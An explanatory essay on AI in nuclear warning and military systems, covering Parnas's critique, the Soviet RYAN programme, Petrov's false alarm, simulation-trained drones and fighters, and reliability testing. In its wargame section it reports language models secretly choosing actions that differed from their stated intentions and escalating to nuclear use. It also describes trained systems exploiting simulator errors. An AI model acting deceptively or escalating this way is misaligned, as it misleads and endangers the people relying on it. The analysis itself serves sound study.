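No country has fired nuclear missiles at another, so a system meant to warn of such an attack or stop it has no examples to learn from. Its designers have to rely on assumptions about what an attack would look like.

### Parnas's case against missile-defence software

Parnas had worked on software for military aircraft for more than eight years. Even minor changes to that software required extensive ground tests and then flights in conditions close to battle. Bugs still turned up in combat after these tests, which a missile shield would not get.

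In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) also explained that programmers needed to know how the enemy's missiles behaved to decide how to recognise them, how often to sample the sensors and how to filter out noise. Wrong guesses were likely to cause "subtle but fatal errors" in the code. He also did not expect the system to keep working tolerably well as parts of it failed. He had seen that succeed only under four conditions, none of which a missile shield under attack would meet: engineers could predict the likely failures from past ones, parts failed rarely and independently, the system had spare capacity, and a late answer did no lasting harm.

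Some of Parnas's objections to missile defence software apply only to code that people write line by line. He thought programmers could not keep track of all the conditions that might arise in such a huge program. The AI he distrusted most in 1985 used rules of thumb collected from human experts, and he doubted that any human could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy. A machine learning system doesn't need people to write those rules or experts to copy, but it does need labelled recordings of enemy warheads and decoys, which don't exist for an attack that has never happened. If engineers simulate the decoys, their guesses about the enemy go into the training data instead of the code.

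Parnas's argument about mathematical proof also still partly holds. In 1985 specialists considered a 500-line program large for a proof of correctness, and engineers have since proved far larger programs correct. But such a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and nobody knew enough about a future attack to write a specification they could trust. Anyone trying to prove that a neural network is safe would face the same problem.

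An imperfect shield could still be useful, since an attacker unsure how well it works may decide not to attack. Parnas was judging a more ambitious goal, President Reagan's promise to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". A warning system has less room for error than a shield meant to deter, because the leaders it warns must decide within minutes whether to believe it.

### How the Soviet Union looked for signs of an attack

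The Soviet Union tried to build such a warning system. The KGB and East Germany's foreign intelligence service worked on it together from 1981 to 1989, according to *Forecasting Nuclear War* by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer. They called it RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". The name, sometimes written VRYAN, covers both a computer model of the balance of power and a worldwide search for signs of an attack.

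Much of what outsiders know about the model comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that the US government released in 2015. The KGB began using the model in 1979. It held 40,000 weighted items of military, political and economic data, and about 200 employees kept it up to date. It expressed Soviet power as a percentage of American power. Its experts considered the Soviet Union safe at 60 and preferred 70. Below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. By 1984 the score was 45.

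This score measured only American superiority, not the chance of an attack. KGB analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it ever became decisively superior. The data items reportedly reflected what the Soviets thought had decided the Second World War. The score may have been roughly right, since American simulations also suggested that a surprise attack would destroy most Soviet nuclear forces. More data on the balance of power could not have corrected the mistaken assumption that linked weakness to attack. The Board suspected that a numerical score appealed to the Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers.

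The search for signs began in 1981, when the KGB's chief, Yuri Andropov, told his officers that the new American administration was preparing for war. A new unit had until that November to work out what to look for, although its staff asked for more time. Some field officers thought the rush had produced poorly conceived requirements.

A later version of the list survives in the KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984). Its political section alone has 53 detailed indicators, including an unusual number of official cars parked at the White House, former presidents arriving in Washington, and officials suddenly leaving dinners early. The military section lists both real preparations, such as moving nuclear weapons out of storage, and routine-looking events, such as bans on leave.

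With so many indicators, some will appear by chance. If each of the 53 had a 5% chance of appearing in an ordinary week, independently of the others, at least one would appear in 93% of weeks ($1 - 0.95^{53}$).

In practice the indicators were not independent, which makes them harder to interpret. Suppose ten indicators are each twice as likely before an attack as at other times. If they were independent, seeing all ten would multiply the odds of an attack by $2^{10}$, or 1,024. But any emergency in Washington would fill the car park, cancel trips and empty dinner parties at once. If the ten always appear together, seeing them all only doubles the odds. An analyst who counted them separately would overstate the evidence by a factor of about 500.

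### How the reports went bad

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Scharre gives RYAN as an example of a warning system fed bogus data. KGB officers abroad were judged on how much information they brought in, so they had a reason to report even meaningless information.

The KGB seems to have seen part of this danger. An officer who knew that headquarters was looking for lit windows could easily find some. *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984) records talks between East German intelligence and a KGB delegation led by Major General Shapkin. The KGB gave its operational units tasks based on the list of indicators rather than the list itself, partly for secrecy and partly to avoid "boilerplate language" in their reports.

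Shapkin also warned against being misled by the number of signs, and wanted to keep only those that any surprise attack would have to produce. That would reduce false alarms, but it is hard to know which signs those are when nobody has seen an attack. Shapkin accepted that a real attack might not produce all the expected signs, because about a third of Western nuclear forces were always at high readiness.

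American intelligence may have made the data worse. The FBI told the Board that some double agents had passed on US-supplied material that the Soviets could read as evidence of plans to strike first. This would have been a problem even if every KGB officer had reported honestly.

People still disagree about how frightened the Soviet leaders were. In 1984, US intelligence estimates dismissed their talk of war as propaganda. In 1990, the Board concluded that the fear was probably real, and that the United States might have put relations "on a hair trigger" in 1983, the year of Able Archer, a NATO exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive, which spent 12 years getting the Board's review released, considers it the strongest evidence that the danger was real, but acknowledges that historians disagree vehemently. Even with hindsight and access to secret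 files, experts cannot agree on the correct label for one side's intentions.

### The false alarm of September 1983

One night in September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker outside Moscow when the Soviet satellite warning system reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more.

According to Scharre, Petrov drew on several things the satellite system did not provide. He knew the system was new and that new technology of this kind often fails. He also thought an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles, because a small strike would provoke retaliation but not prevent it. He then called the early-warning radar stations, which had detected nothing. Petrov later said he had thought the chance of a real attack was 50/50, but had a funny feeling in his gut. He reported a malfunction. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected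 off clouds as missile launches.

The radar check may have been weaker evidence than it sounds. Radars around the Soviet border gave about 13 minutes' warning of American land-based missiles, while the new satellites and longer-range radars gave about 30, according to the Board's figures. If Petrov called the border radars soon after the first alarm, they would have detected nothing even in a real attack. In that case, his conclusion rested mainly on his distrust of the equipment and his judgement about American strategy.

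### How many alarms would be real

Petrov was right to hesitate for a more general reason. Suppose the chance of an attack on any one day is 1 in 100,000, a warning system detects 99% of attacks, and it gives one false alarm every 1,000 days. Over 100,000 days, or about 274 years, it would give about 100 false alarms and one real one. More exactly, the chance that an alarm is real is

$\frac{0.99 \times 0.00001}{0.99 \times 0.00001 + 0.001 \times 0.99999} \approx 0.0098$

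or about 1%. Perfect detection would hardly change this. Making false alarms ten times rarer would raise the chance to 9%.

A second sensor helps much more if its errors are independent of the first sensor's. With two such sensors, each as good as this one, an alarm from both would have a 91% chance of being real. If the second detected nothing when it should have detected missiles, the chance would fall to about 1 in 10,000. But if somebody loads a training tape that feeds both displays, their agreement adds no evidence of an attack. The American warning system has also mistakenly reported incoming Soviet missiles on several occasions (Borning, 1987).

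The least certain number in this calculation is the base rate, 1 in 100,000. There have been about 24,000 days since 1960, none with a nuclear missile attack. If the risk had been a constant 1 in 8,000 a day, there would still have been about a 5% chance of no attacks, and a risk of 1 in a million a day is easily consistent with the record. The chance that an alarm is real falls from 11% at the higher of these risks to 0.1% at the lower.

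The risk also changes with events. With this imaginary system, Petrov's 50/50 estimate would have been correct if the risk that day was 1 in 1,000. That is a hundred times the starting assumption, but US-Soviet relations were very bad, and a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner weeks before. Estimating how much a crisis raises the risk is as hard as forecasting the start of a war, and there are no past attacks to check the estimate against.

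### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested language models by putting them in charge of imaginary countries. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simple conflict scenarios. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in an imaginary crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary of their results in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended heavily on how the scenario was framed.

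Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, then ran longer games with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action that did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program occasionally replaced a player's action with a more extreme one and told only that player that it was an accident.

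In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets in the disputed area. The table shows the share of games in which each model reached each of three levels of escalation.

| Model | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
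| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

All-out war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents escalated its already extreme choices. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. Threats usually failed, with opponents backing down after only 25% of nuclear-level actions.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline but won six of the eight with one. Its median peak level of escalation rose from 175 to 900, on a scale where 1,000 is all-out war. Payne suggests that its safety training made it reluctant to escalate but did not rule out escalation. This is plausible but unproven, because the games with deadlines also used different scenarios from those without, and the number of games is small. In practice, a model's restraint in one kind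 of crisis is poor evidence of restraint in another.

The results most relevant to attack warning are the models' predictions of each other's moves. These predictions were usually fairly close in games without deadlines, but in games with deadlines they sometimes failed at the decisive moment. In one game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's habit of "crying wolf" might hide a real strike, yet predicted only a nuclear threat. GPT-5.2 destroyed it that same turn. Gemini had learned from its opponent's past restraint, and anyone trying to predict a first attack has only that kind of evidence to learn from.

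### What the games measure

A game like this measures how a model behaves when asked to play a national leader in a contest with a winner. The prompts shaped much of that behaviour. They described one side's leader as risk-tolerant, with a reputation for unpredictability, and some included a warning to the aggressor that its opportunity might not come again. Claude cited that warning as a reason to press its advantage. Some of what looks like a model's personality may therefore be a response to the prompt.

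The models also learned about nuclear crises from text. They used the ideas of Cold War strategists without prompting, including the "madman" theory that a leader can gain from seeming irrational. Payne notes that this literature often treats tactical nuclear weapons as usable. Thrillers and war games probably contribute too, and their crises tend to escalate because that makes a better story. Real leaders have avoided using nuclear weapons since 1945, but people have far less to write about when a crisis ends quietly.

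Payne calls the rate of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards. That comparison is not quite fair, because people might also use nuclear weapons more freely in a game than in life, and Payne's games had no human players. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with experts, which is fairer, but they tested older models on only one kind of crisis. Developers have also replaced the models Payne tested, so the exact rates may already be out of date.

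The games also leave out the judgment Petrov had to make, which was whether the reported missiles existed. The models saw what their opponent had done, although they could not tell accidents from deliberate moves.

### Could a model have reached Petrov's conclusion?

A broadly trained language model could probably give all of Petrov's reasons, since they are general knowledge: new equipment fails, five missiles make a poor first strike, and another sensor should confirm the attack. A model could also do the base-rate arithmetic, which few people do well under pressure. This makes it a much better candidate for Petrov's role than a conventional program that launches a response when its missile count reaches five.

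But asking today's models about Petrov's night would be a poor test, because their training data almost certainly include the story and its ending. A fair test needs unfamiliar cases, including some in which a real attack looks like a malfunction. Experts can invent such cases, but the answer key would then consist of their opinions.

This is why Scharre's question about reliability is so hard to answer. Scharre adds that the model's own explanation would not settle it, because if the model put the chance of an attack at 70% and gave its reasons, those reasons might not reflect how it arrived at the number.

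Nobody had verified Petrov's judgment either. He relied on a gut feeling, and another officer might have reported the alarm as genuine. Every nuclear warning that people have handled was a false alarm, so the record contains no evidence of how well they would recognise a real attack. In principle, engineers could test a model on the same false alarms, and on thousands of variations, far more thoroughly than any army tests its officers.

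That reply weakens Scharre's objection, but it doesn't justify handing the decision to a model. A model that dismissed every alarm would score 100% on false alarms, so a good score doesn't show that it would recognize a real attack. People haven't been tested on a real attack either, but the existing arrangements have at least got through several actual false alarms without a launch. A new system would have to build even that limited record, which could take a very long time. Scharre also thinks people should keep such decisions because they understand the moral stakes.

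### An AI that argues only for a false alarm

Scharre opposes using AI to estimate the probability of an attack, but suggests a narrower use. During an alarm, officers could ask an AI system to make the best case that it is false. Engineers would train the system to be biased toward that conclusion. It might suggest that somebody had loaded a training tape, that another country had launched a research rocket, or that the satellites had detected sunlit clouds, and the officers would then check these possibilities.

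A system that suggests causes for false alarms avoids much of the data problem, because false alarms have happened and investigators have found the causes of many of them. Engineers could replay past cases and measure how often the system suggested the right cause, and how quickly. In Petrov's case, a useful suggestion would have been to check the angle of the sun.

However, officers should give no weight to how persuasive the system is. If it can argue just as persuasively during a real attack that the alarm is false, then only the checks are evidence of a false alarm. Finding a training tape in the machine would settle the matter, while an argument that the enemy has no motive to attack would give officers little new reason to doubt the alarm. They would also need to guard against trusting the system too much, especially with only minutes to decide.

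In 1990 the Board recommended a more balanced approach, in which intelligence analysts would set out each plausible interpretation, estimate its probability, and then assess the danger of wrongly rejecting it. A system that presents only the case for a false alarm covers one interpretation, which may be enough when a red screen already indicates an attack. But an enemy that learned how the system worked could try to make the start of an attack look like a malfunction, perhaps by launching just five missiles first.

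## How far can simulation replace real experience?

When engineers have no real examples, they can try to create their own with a simulator, a program that calculates what would happen in some part of the world, such as how an aircraft would respond to its controls. A model can practise much faster in a simulator than in reality, and it can crash repeatedly without doing real damage.

### Training by trial and error

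The usual method is reinforcement learning. The simulator gives the model a situation, the model chooses an action, and the simulator returns a new situation and a score called the reward. Over millions of trials, training makes the actions that led to high total rewards more likely. Engineers then copy the trained model onto a real machine, a step called transfer.

A racing drone called Swift shows how this works in detail. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, trained a small neural network to fly it through a course of seven square gates. At each step the network receives 31 numbers, which describe the drone's own motion, the corners of the next gate and the previous command. It outputs four numbers, one for total thrust and three for how fast to rotate. The reward at time *t* is

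$r_t = r_t^{\text{prog}} + r_t^{\text{perc}} + r_t^{\text{cmd}} - r_t^{\text{crash}}$

The first term rewards progress towards the next gate, the second rewards keeping that gate in the camera's view, and the third favours smooth commands. The last is a penalty of 5 for hitting a gate or leaving the permitted area. With 100 simulated drones flying at once, 100 million steps took 50 minutes on one workstation.

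If engineers reward only the final result, an untrained model that never finishes a lap will learn nothing. Smaller rewards along the way solve this problem, but DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), in *AlphaDogfight Trials*, warn that such rewards tend to encourage behaviour the designers did not intend. They preferred a curriculum, in which the model starts with an easy version of the task and moves to a harder one each time it wins often enough.

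### Why a model exploits the simulator's mistakes

A system usually performs worse in reality than in the simulator where it was trained, a difference called the simulation-to-reality gap. The gap comes partly from ordinary inaccuracy, since no simulator models air resistance or camera noise exactly. Optimisation widens it, because searching for the highest score favours behaviour that scores better in the simulator than it would in reality.

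Suppose a million ways of flying are equally good in reality, but the simulator's score for each is off by a random amount, normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point. The highest-scoring one will look nearly five points better than it is. Seldin's archer, picked after one lucky shot, shows the same bias, but a second shot would probably reveal that the first was luck. Running the simulator again repeats the same error. More training can therefore make matters worse, because the model finds and exploits increasingly obscure errors in the simulator.

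### Fitting a correction from real flights

To measure the gap between simulation and reality, Kaufmann's team recorded three flights of the real drone on the track, about 50 seconds in total, while external cameras measured its exact position. The drone's own estimate of its position drifted partly at random, so they fitted a statistical model that could generate many plausible drifts. Errors in the simulated motion were nearly the same each time, so they estimated these from the five most similar moments in the recording. They added both corrections to the simulator and trained for another 20 million steps. A second round of measuring and retraining changed the lap time by only about 0.02 seconds.

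In June 2022, Swift raced three human champions in a hangar near Zurich, according to the University of Zurich's *Drone race*. The humans had practised on the track for a week. Swift won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time by half a second. It lost four races by colliding with the opponent, four by hitting a gate and two by being slower. The drones had the same weight and motors, but Swift had motion sensors that the humans lacked, and it reacted in 40 milliseconds, compared with about 220 for expert pilots.

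The correction applied to one drone on one track under one kind of lighting, and Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that Swift could fail if the lighting changed. Guido de Croon, a drone researcher at Delft University of Technology, said wind and less clearly marked gates were also unsolved problems, according to Scimex's *Swift AI system can beat professional human drone pilots*. In April 2025 a drone from Delft also beat human champions, at a competition in Abu Dhabi.

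Fifty seconds of data were enough because the track was fixed and the errors barely changed between flights. An air force can collect similar data on its own aircraft, but not on an attack that has not happened yet.

### Making reality one more variant

Domain randomisation needs no real data. Engineers vary the simulator's settings from one trial to the next, for instance the aircraft's weight, the wind and the delay in its controls, and train a model to do well on average:

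$\max_{\pi} \; E_{\xi \sim P}\left[R(\pi, \xi)\right]$

Here π is the model's way of choosing actions, ξ is one set of simulator settings, *P* is the distribution engineers draw those settings from, and *R* is the total reward. A trick that depends on one wrong setting stops working because the setting keeps changing. If *P* is wide enough, the real world should be like one more variant of the simulator for the model.

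But engineers have to guess *P*. Suppose they set ranges for 20 properties, and each range independently has a 95% chance of containing the true value. The chance that all 20 do is $0.95^{20}$, or 36%. Wider ranges would raise that chance, but a model that must cope with every combination of values tends to fly cautiously. Widening the ranges also doesn't help if the simulator leaves out a property.

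Kaufmann's team tested a randomised model and a conventional planner in simulations with more realistic motion or noisier sensing. Neither could complete a lap, although the planner had been the fastest system under ideal conditions. The test was somewhat unfair to the other systems, because its noise came from the same recordings the team had used to correct Swift. When the team gave those systems the same model of sensor noise, they got further round the track, but only Swift finished reliably.

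### From simulated dogfights to real aircraft

In August 2020 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held the final of a contest between AI programs flying simulated F-16s at close range. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) reports that the program from Heron Systems, a small company, beat seven rivals and then beat an experienced F-16 pilot by five fights to none. The contestants could practise against programs built by a Johns Hopkins laboratory. DeMay and colleagues trained the best of these through self-play, in which each new version fights saved copies of earlier ones and meets the stronger copies more often.

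The human pilot had to fight in a virtual-reality headset, while Heron's program was given the exact state of both aircraft, something Aviation Today (2020) notes never happens in combat. The program won largely with head-on shots, which fighter pilots seldom use, according to GTRI, the Georgia Tech institute that entered a rival program. The shots may have been a good tactic that people avoid because it is so hard to execute, but they may also have been partly a product of the simulation. DARPA's programme manager, Colonel Dan Javorsek, told The Next Web (2020) that modelling and simulation is "doomed to succeed", and said the AI might have latched onto "some weird digital artifact".

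Later tests replaced the simulated parts with real ones a few at a time. Most of these tests used the X-62A, a modified F-16 with a safety pilot who can switch off the AI.

| Test | Real | Simulated, or supplied to the AI | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaDogfight, August 2020 | The human pilot | Both aircraft, weapons, perfect information | AI won 5–0 |
| X-62A, December 2022 | The AI's aircraft | Opponents and weapons | 12 test flights, no major problems |
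| X-62A, 2023 | Both aircraft | Weapons, perfect information | Safe dogfights, no winner announced |
| Have Remy, autumn 2025 | The AI's aircraft | The incoming missile | AI flew largely as it had in simulation |
| Have Heat, 2026 | Both aircraft and an infrared sensor | Weapons | 27 intercepts in eight flights |

DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports "some differences compared to simulation-based results" in the first flights but does not describe them. Dogfights against crewed F-16s took further work. Kohler's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (2024) reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, and the safety pilots never had to switch off the AI. This is good evidence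 that a learned model can fly a fighter safely under supervision, but little evidence of who would win. GZERO Media's *The military jet that acts alone* (2024) notes that the military did not announce a result.

Have Remy, a project of the US Air Force Test Pilot School and Lockheed Martin, tested whether behaviour learned in simulation carries over to real flight. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) describes billions of simulated missions, run within hours, in which models learned to dodge missiles. These early simulations were simple and heavily randomised. The best models moved on to more detailed simulations, and at least five of them flew the real aircraft. They mostly rolled and weaved as expected, but to turn left, one model banked right and pushed the nose down, so that the crew floated in their seats. Participants told Aerospace America that the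 behaviour did carry over, and that this was what they set out to test, not whether the AI escaped every missile.

Randomisation therefore worked here, though it had failed in the drone-racing comparison. A racing drone that is half a metre off course may hit a gate, while a fighter in open sky has room for error. The Have Remy models also trained in better simulators before they flew. But the missile existed only in software, so these flights could not test whether real missiles turn more sharply than the simulated one.

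Have Heat added a real sensor. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports that the AI used live infrared data to intercept a T-38 training jet. The announcement doesn't give the number of failed attempts or indicate that the T-38 tried to escape. In July 2026 DARPA also began flying AI on converted F-16s that keep their ordinary sensors and software. Brigadier General James Valpiani, who then ran the programme, told Aerospace America that earlier models had "perfect" information, and that the new flights would progress from one-on-one fights to four against four, with uncertainty, deception and degraded equipment. Six years after the 5–0 result, flight tests have only started to reach these conditions, which are the hardest to simulate.

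### Rendered pictures

To train recognition systems, engineers can render images of objects from three-dimensional computer models. Every label is correct because the program placed the object, and a rare vehicle takes no more effort to render than a common one. But compared with real images, the rendered ones have surfaces that are too smooth, the wrong kind of noise and too little background clutter.

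The usual remedy is to mix in some real images. *RarePlanes* (Shermeyer et al., 2020) combined 253 satellite scenes containing 14,700 hand-labelled aircraft with 50,000 rendered images. Detectors trained only on rendered images did clearly worse on real ones than detectors trained on the full real set, but fine-tuning on about a tenth of the real images closed most of the gap. This could save most of the labelling for a common airliner, but even a tenth of the real images may be unobtainable for an aircraft that an enemy keeps in a hangar.

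Inkawhich and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging a Gap in SAR-ATR*, tried the harder case of training only on simulated radar images. Their system eventually recognised the vehicles, which were of ten types, in more than 95% of real images. The result is impressive, but the simulations relied on detailed models of the same vehicles that appeared in the real images. An army seldom knows a new enemy vehicle that well, let alone what its crew will attach to it.

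Rendering can also create a new shortcut. Suppose all the pictures of a rare launcher are rendered and all the pictures of ordinary trucks are photographs. A model can then get a perfect training score by labeling anything that looks rendered as a launcher. Nothing looks rendered in the field, so the model would never report a launcher there. Engineers can prevent this by rendering the trucks as well.

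These older experiments used carefully matched data, and getting good results in real use still seems to be harder. In February 2026 Major Christopher Clark, an AI lead in the US Marine Corps, said, without giving figures, that synthetic training data are very clean and that systems trained on them often work badly once deployed, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Defense Officials Highlight ‘Problem-First’ Approach to AI Development* (2026).

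### Generated driving scenes

A generative world model learns from recorded video how a scene changes and produces new video in response to a description or a driver's actions, so nobody has to build each street by hand. The British company Wayve presented one such model, GAIA-1, in 2023, after training it on 4,700 hours of driving in London. In February 2026, Waymo introduced a world model based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. It generates matching camera and laser-scanner data, including for scenes that Waymo's cars have rarely encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road.

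Such scenes are useful for practice, but the world model itself learned from few examples of rare events. A tornado it generates may look right but move wrongly, and there may be no recording to compare it with. Generated storms have the same problem, although meteorologists can at least check them against physical laws. A generator also doesn't show how often a scene occurs, and someone still has to decide which scenes matter. Nine months after Waymo's announcement, its cars drove into the construction closure near Burlingame, a far more ordinary hazard than a tornado.

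### What a simulator knows and what it assumes

Simulators work best where the underlying laws are known and engineers can check the result. A simulation of an F-16's motion can draw on known physics and decades of flight tests. Geometry determines which parts of a ship a radar can detect from a given angle. An enemy missile's range is less certain because the figure usually comes from intelligence estimates. The simulated enemy's aims, willingness to take losses and plans to deceive are based only on what the simulator's makers believe.

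Vasankari trained models to command opposing groups of ships in a simulation of the northern Baltic, using a 100-by-100 grid derived from an aerial image. The simulation included missiles, guns, electronic warfare and islands to hide behind, and each side had incomplete information about the other. With a carefully designed reward, the models found workable tactics without being taught naval doctrine. But the simulator was deliberately simple, and Vasankari concludes that a shortage of realistic simulators and operational data keeps such research at the demonstration stage.

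A NATO research group that included Vasankari reviewed 20 papers on reinforcement learning for military decisions. Nearly all used purpose-built simulators, and none had tested its results in the real world.

The way a simulator models random setbacks also includes an assumption about the enemy. Vasankari suggests treating shocks such as equipment failures and enemy contact as a Poisson process, a model of random arrivals that also fits the outbreak of wars. This is reasonable for engine failures. But suppose each of ten ships has a 1% chance of losing communications in a given hour. If the losses are independent, the chance that all ten ships lose communications in the same hour is $0.01^{10}$, or one in a hundred billion billion. A fleet trained in that simulator would almost never experience this, but an enemy with a powerful jammer might cause it at the start of a conflict.

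### Can simulation find what nobody planned?

A simulator can generate many examples of situations its makers thought of, but those examples can't show that the makers thought of everything. Defenders of simulation can reply that random variation and self-play regularly produce situations nobody planned. Nobody taught the Have Remy model to turn left by banking right or gave Vasankari's ships their tactics. Running more trials also helps, because a dangerous combination of wind, speed and angle that comes up once in a million random trials will come up about a thousand times in a billion.

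The reply holds for new combinations of things the simulator already contains. But a simulator with no decoys will not produce one, even in a trillion trials. Payne's crisis games had a similar limit, since the models could choose only from a fixed list of actions. Self-play can also miss dangers that the simulator does contain. KataGo practised under the exact rules of Go and still lost to the ring attack, because the earlier versions it trained against did not play that way.

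When a simulation turns up something new, engineers have to find out whether it is a discovery or a bug. A test flight settled whether the aircraft could make the left turn, but whether the turn would shake off a real missile depends on the missile. Similarly, whether a new naval tactic would work depends on how an enemy would respond. Officers can play the enemy in an exercise, and skilled ones will try things the programmers left out, which can then be added to the next version of the simulator. But the officers are also guessing what a foreign commander would do.

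## How can a system be tested for an event that has not happened?

A system's users need to know how often it will fail in service, however well it does in simulation. The simplest evidence is a long period of use without a failure, but for rare failures that period must be extremely long.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails in each trial with probability *p*, independently of the other trials. The chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

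$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx \frac{3}{n}$

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. Under the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n* after *n* trials without a failure. If the true rate were higher, *n* trials without a failure would occur less than 5% of the time.

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a car would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it is at least as safe. A fleet of 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would require 96 deaths, or about 8.8 billion miles at the human rate, because the relative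 error shrinks only with the square root of the number of deaths.

For a system that warns of nuclear attack, one false alarm per 100,000 days might be a reasonable limit. To show that the system meets this limit, testers would have to run it for 300,000 days, or about 820 years, without a false alarm. If one occurred in that time, the test would have to last about 1,300 years. Running a hundred copies at once would hardly shorten the test, because they would all monitor the same sky and the same sunlit clouds could trigger false alarms in all of them. The miles driven by a hundred test cars can be added together because the cars encounter different hazards on different roads.

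Quiet days also provide no evidence about missed attacks. The system would have to detect about 300 attacks in a row to show that it misses fewer than one in 100.

### What the driverless mileage shows

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated. But those miles included fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo car, and killed a person in another vehicle. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reports that a motorcyclist ran into the back of a turning Waymo car in September 2025, landed in the path of another car and died in hospital.

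Counting these two deaths raises the upper limit from 3/*n* to about 6.3/*n*, or 2.3 deaths per 100 million miles, about twice the human rate. Lowering the limit to 1.09 would take a total of about 580 million miles with no further deaths. Waymo now drives more than 4 million miles a week, so it would reach that total roughly a year and a half after the end of June.

This comparison is only approximate. The human figure covers all American roads, whereas Waymo has driven mostly on city streets. Waymo's figure also includes both deaths, even though another vehicle hit the Waymo in each crash. Waymo's engineers kept changing the software, so the 271 million miles are not repeated trials of one system.

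More common events give clearer results. Waymo's cars were in about 3 crashes that caused serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers over the same distance, a gap too large to plausibly be chance. An independent IIHS study, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes over about 50 million driverless miles. Waymo also reported no serious crashes in its first 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, where it would have expected 1.2 from human drivers, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had none about 30% of the time.

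Waymo could collect this evidence only by deploying its cars. A government could also deploy a warning system, but it might wait centuries for an attack, and if the system missed one, the government would find out too late.

### Why testing cannot show very high reliability

Engineers had reached a similar conclusion about ordinary software by the early 1990s. Flight-control computers for civil aviation were meant to have about a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a flight. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long testers should expect to wait for such a system to fail once, assuming ten-hour flights. The expected wait was 1.14 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

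They found an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but can be tested quickly. If a program makes one decision a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time falls to 1.3 years. Flight-control software receives ten or more inputs a second, so it does not qualify, but a warning system that makes one decision a day might. Engineers could run it through 300,000 days of data in about eight hours. But only about 24,000 days have passed since 1960, so they would have to simulate the rest and decide the correct answer for each.

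Repairing faults as they appear also brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. In one command-and-control system described in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The paper also cites data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and testing can rule that out only through another long run without failures.

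Littlewood and Strigini also asked what someone with no prior opinion about a program should expect after it has run for $t_0$ hours without failing. Under their assumptions, the chance that it will run for a further *t* hours is

$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$

This gives a system an even chance of running without failure for as long again as it already has, but only a 1 in 11 chance of running for another ten times as long. Anyone more confident than that must have some other reason to be.

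### What other evidence can add

One possible reason to trust a system is that the same developers or methods have produced reliable systems before. If a method has succeeded ten times out of ten, and nothing else is known about it, the formula Littlewood and Strigini use puts the chance of another success at 11/12, or about 92%. That is good for an ordinary product but far from one-in-a-billion assurance. The estimate also assumes the new project resembles the old ones, and nobody has a good way to measure how similar two software projects are.

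Another approach is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and combine the versions' outputs by voting. Experiments showed that this improves reliability, but by much less than it would if the versions failed independently. Some inputs are hard for every team, so when one version fails, the others are more likely to fail too. The same presumably applies to neural networks trained on the same pictures.

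Mathematical proof can also help where engineers have a specification they trust. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler argue that engineers must design a system from the start to make proof and reliability analysis practical, for example by keeping the number of interacting parts small. A large neural network has so many interacting parts that it is nearly the opposite of such a design.

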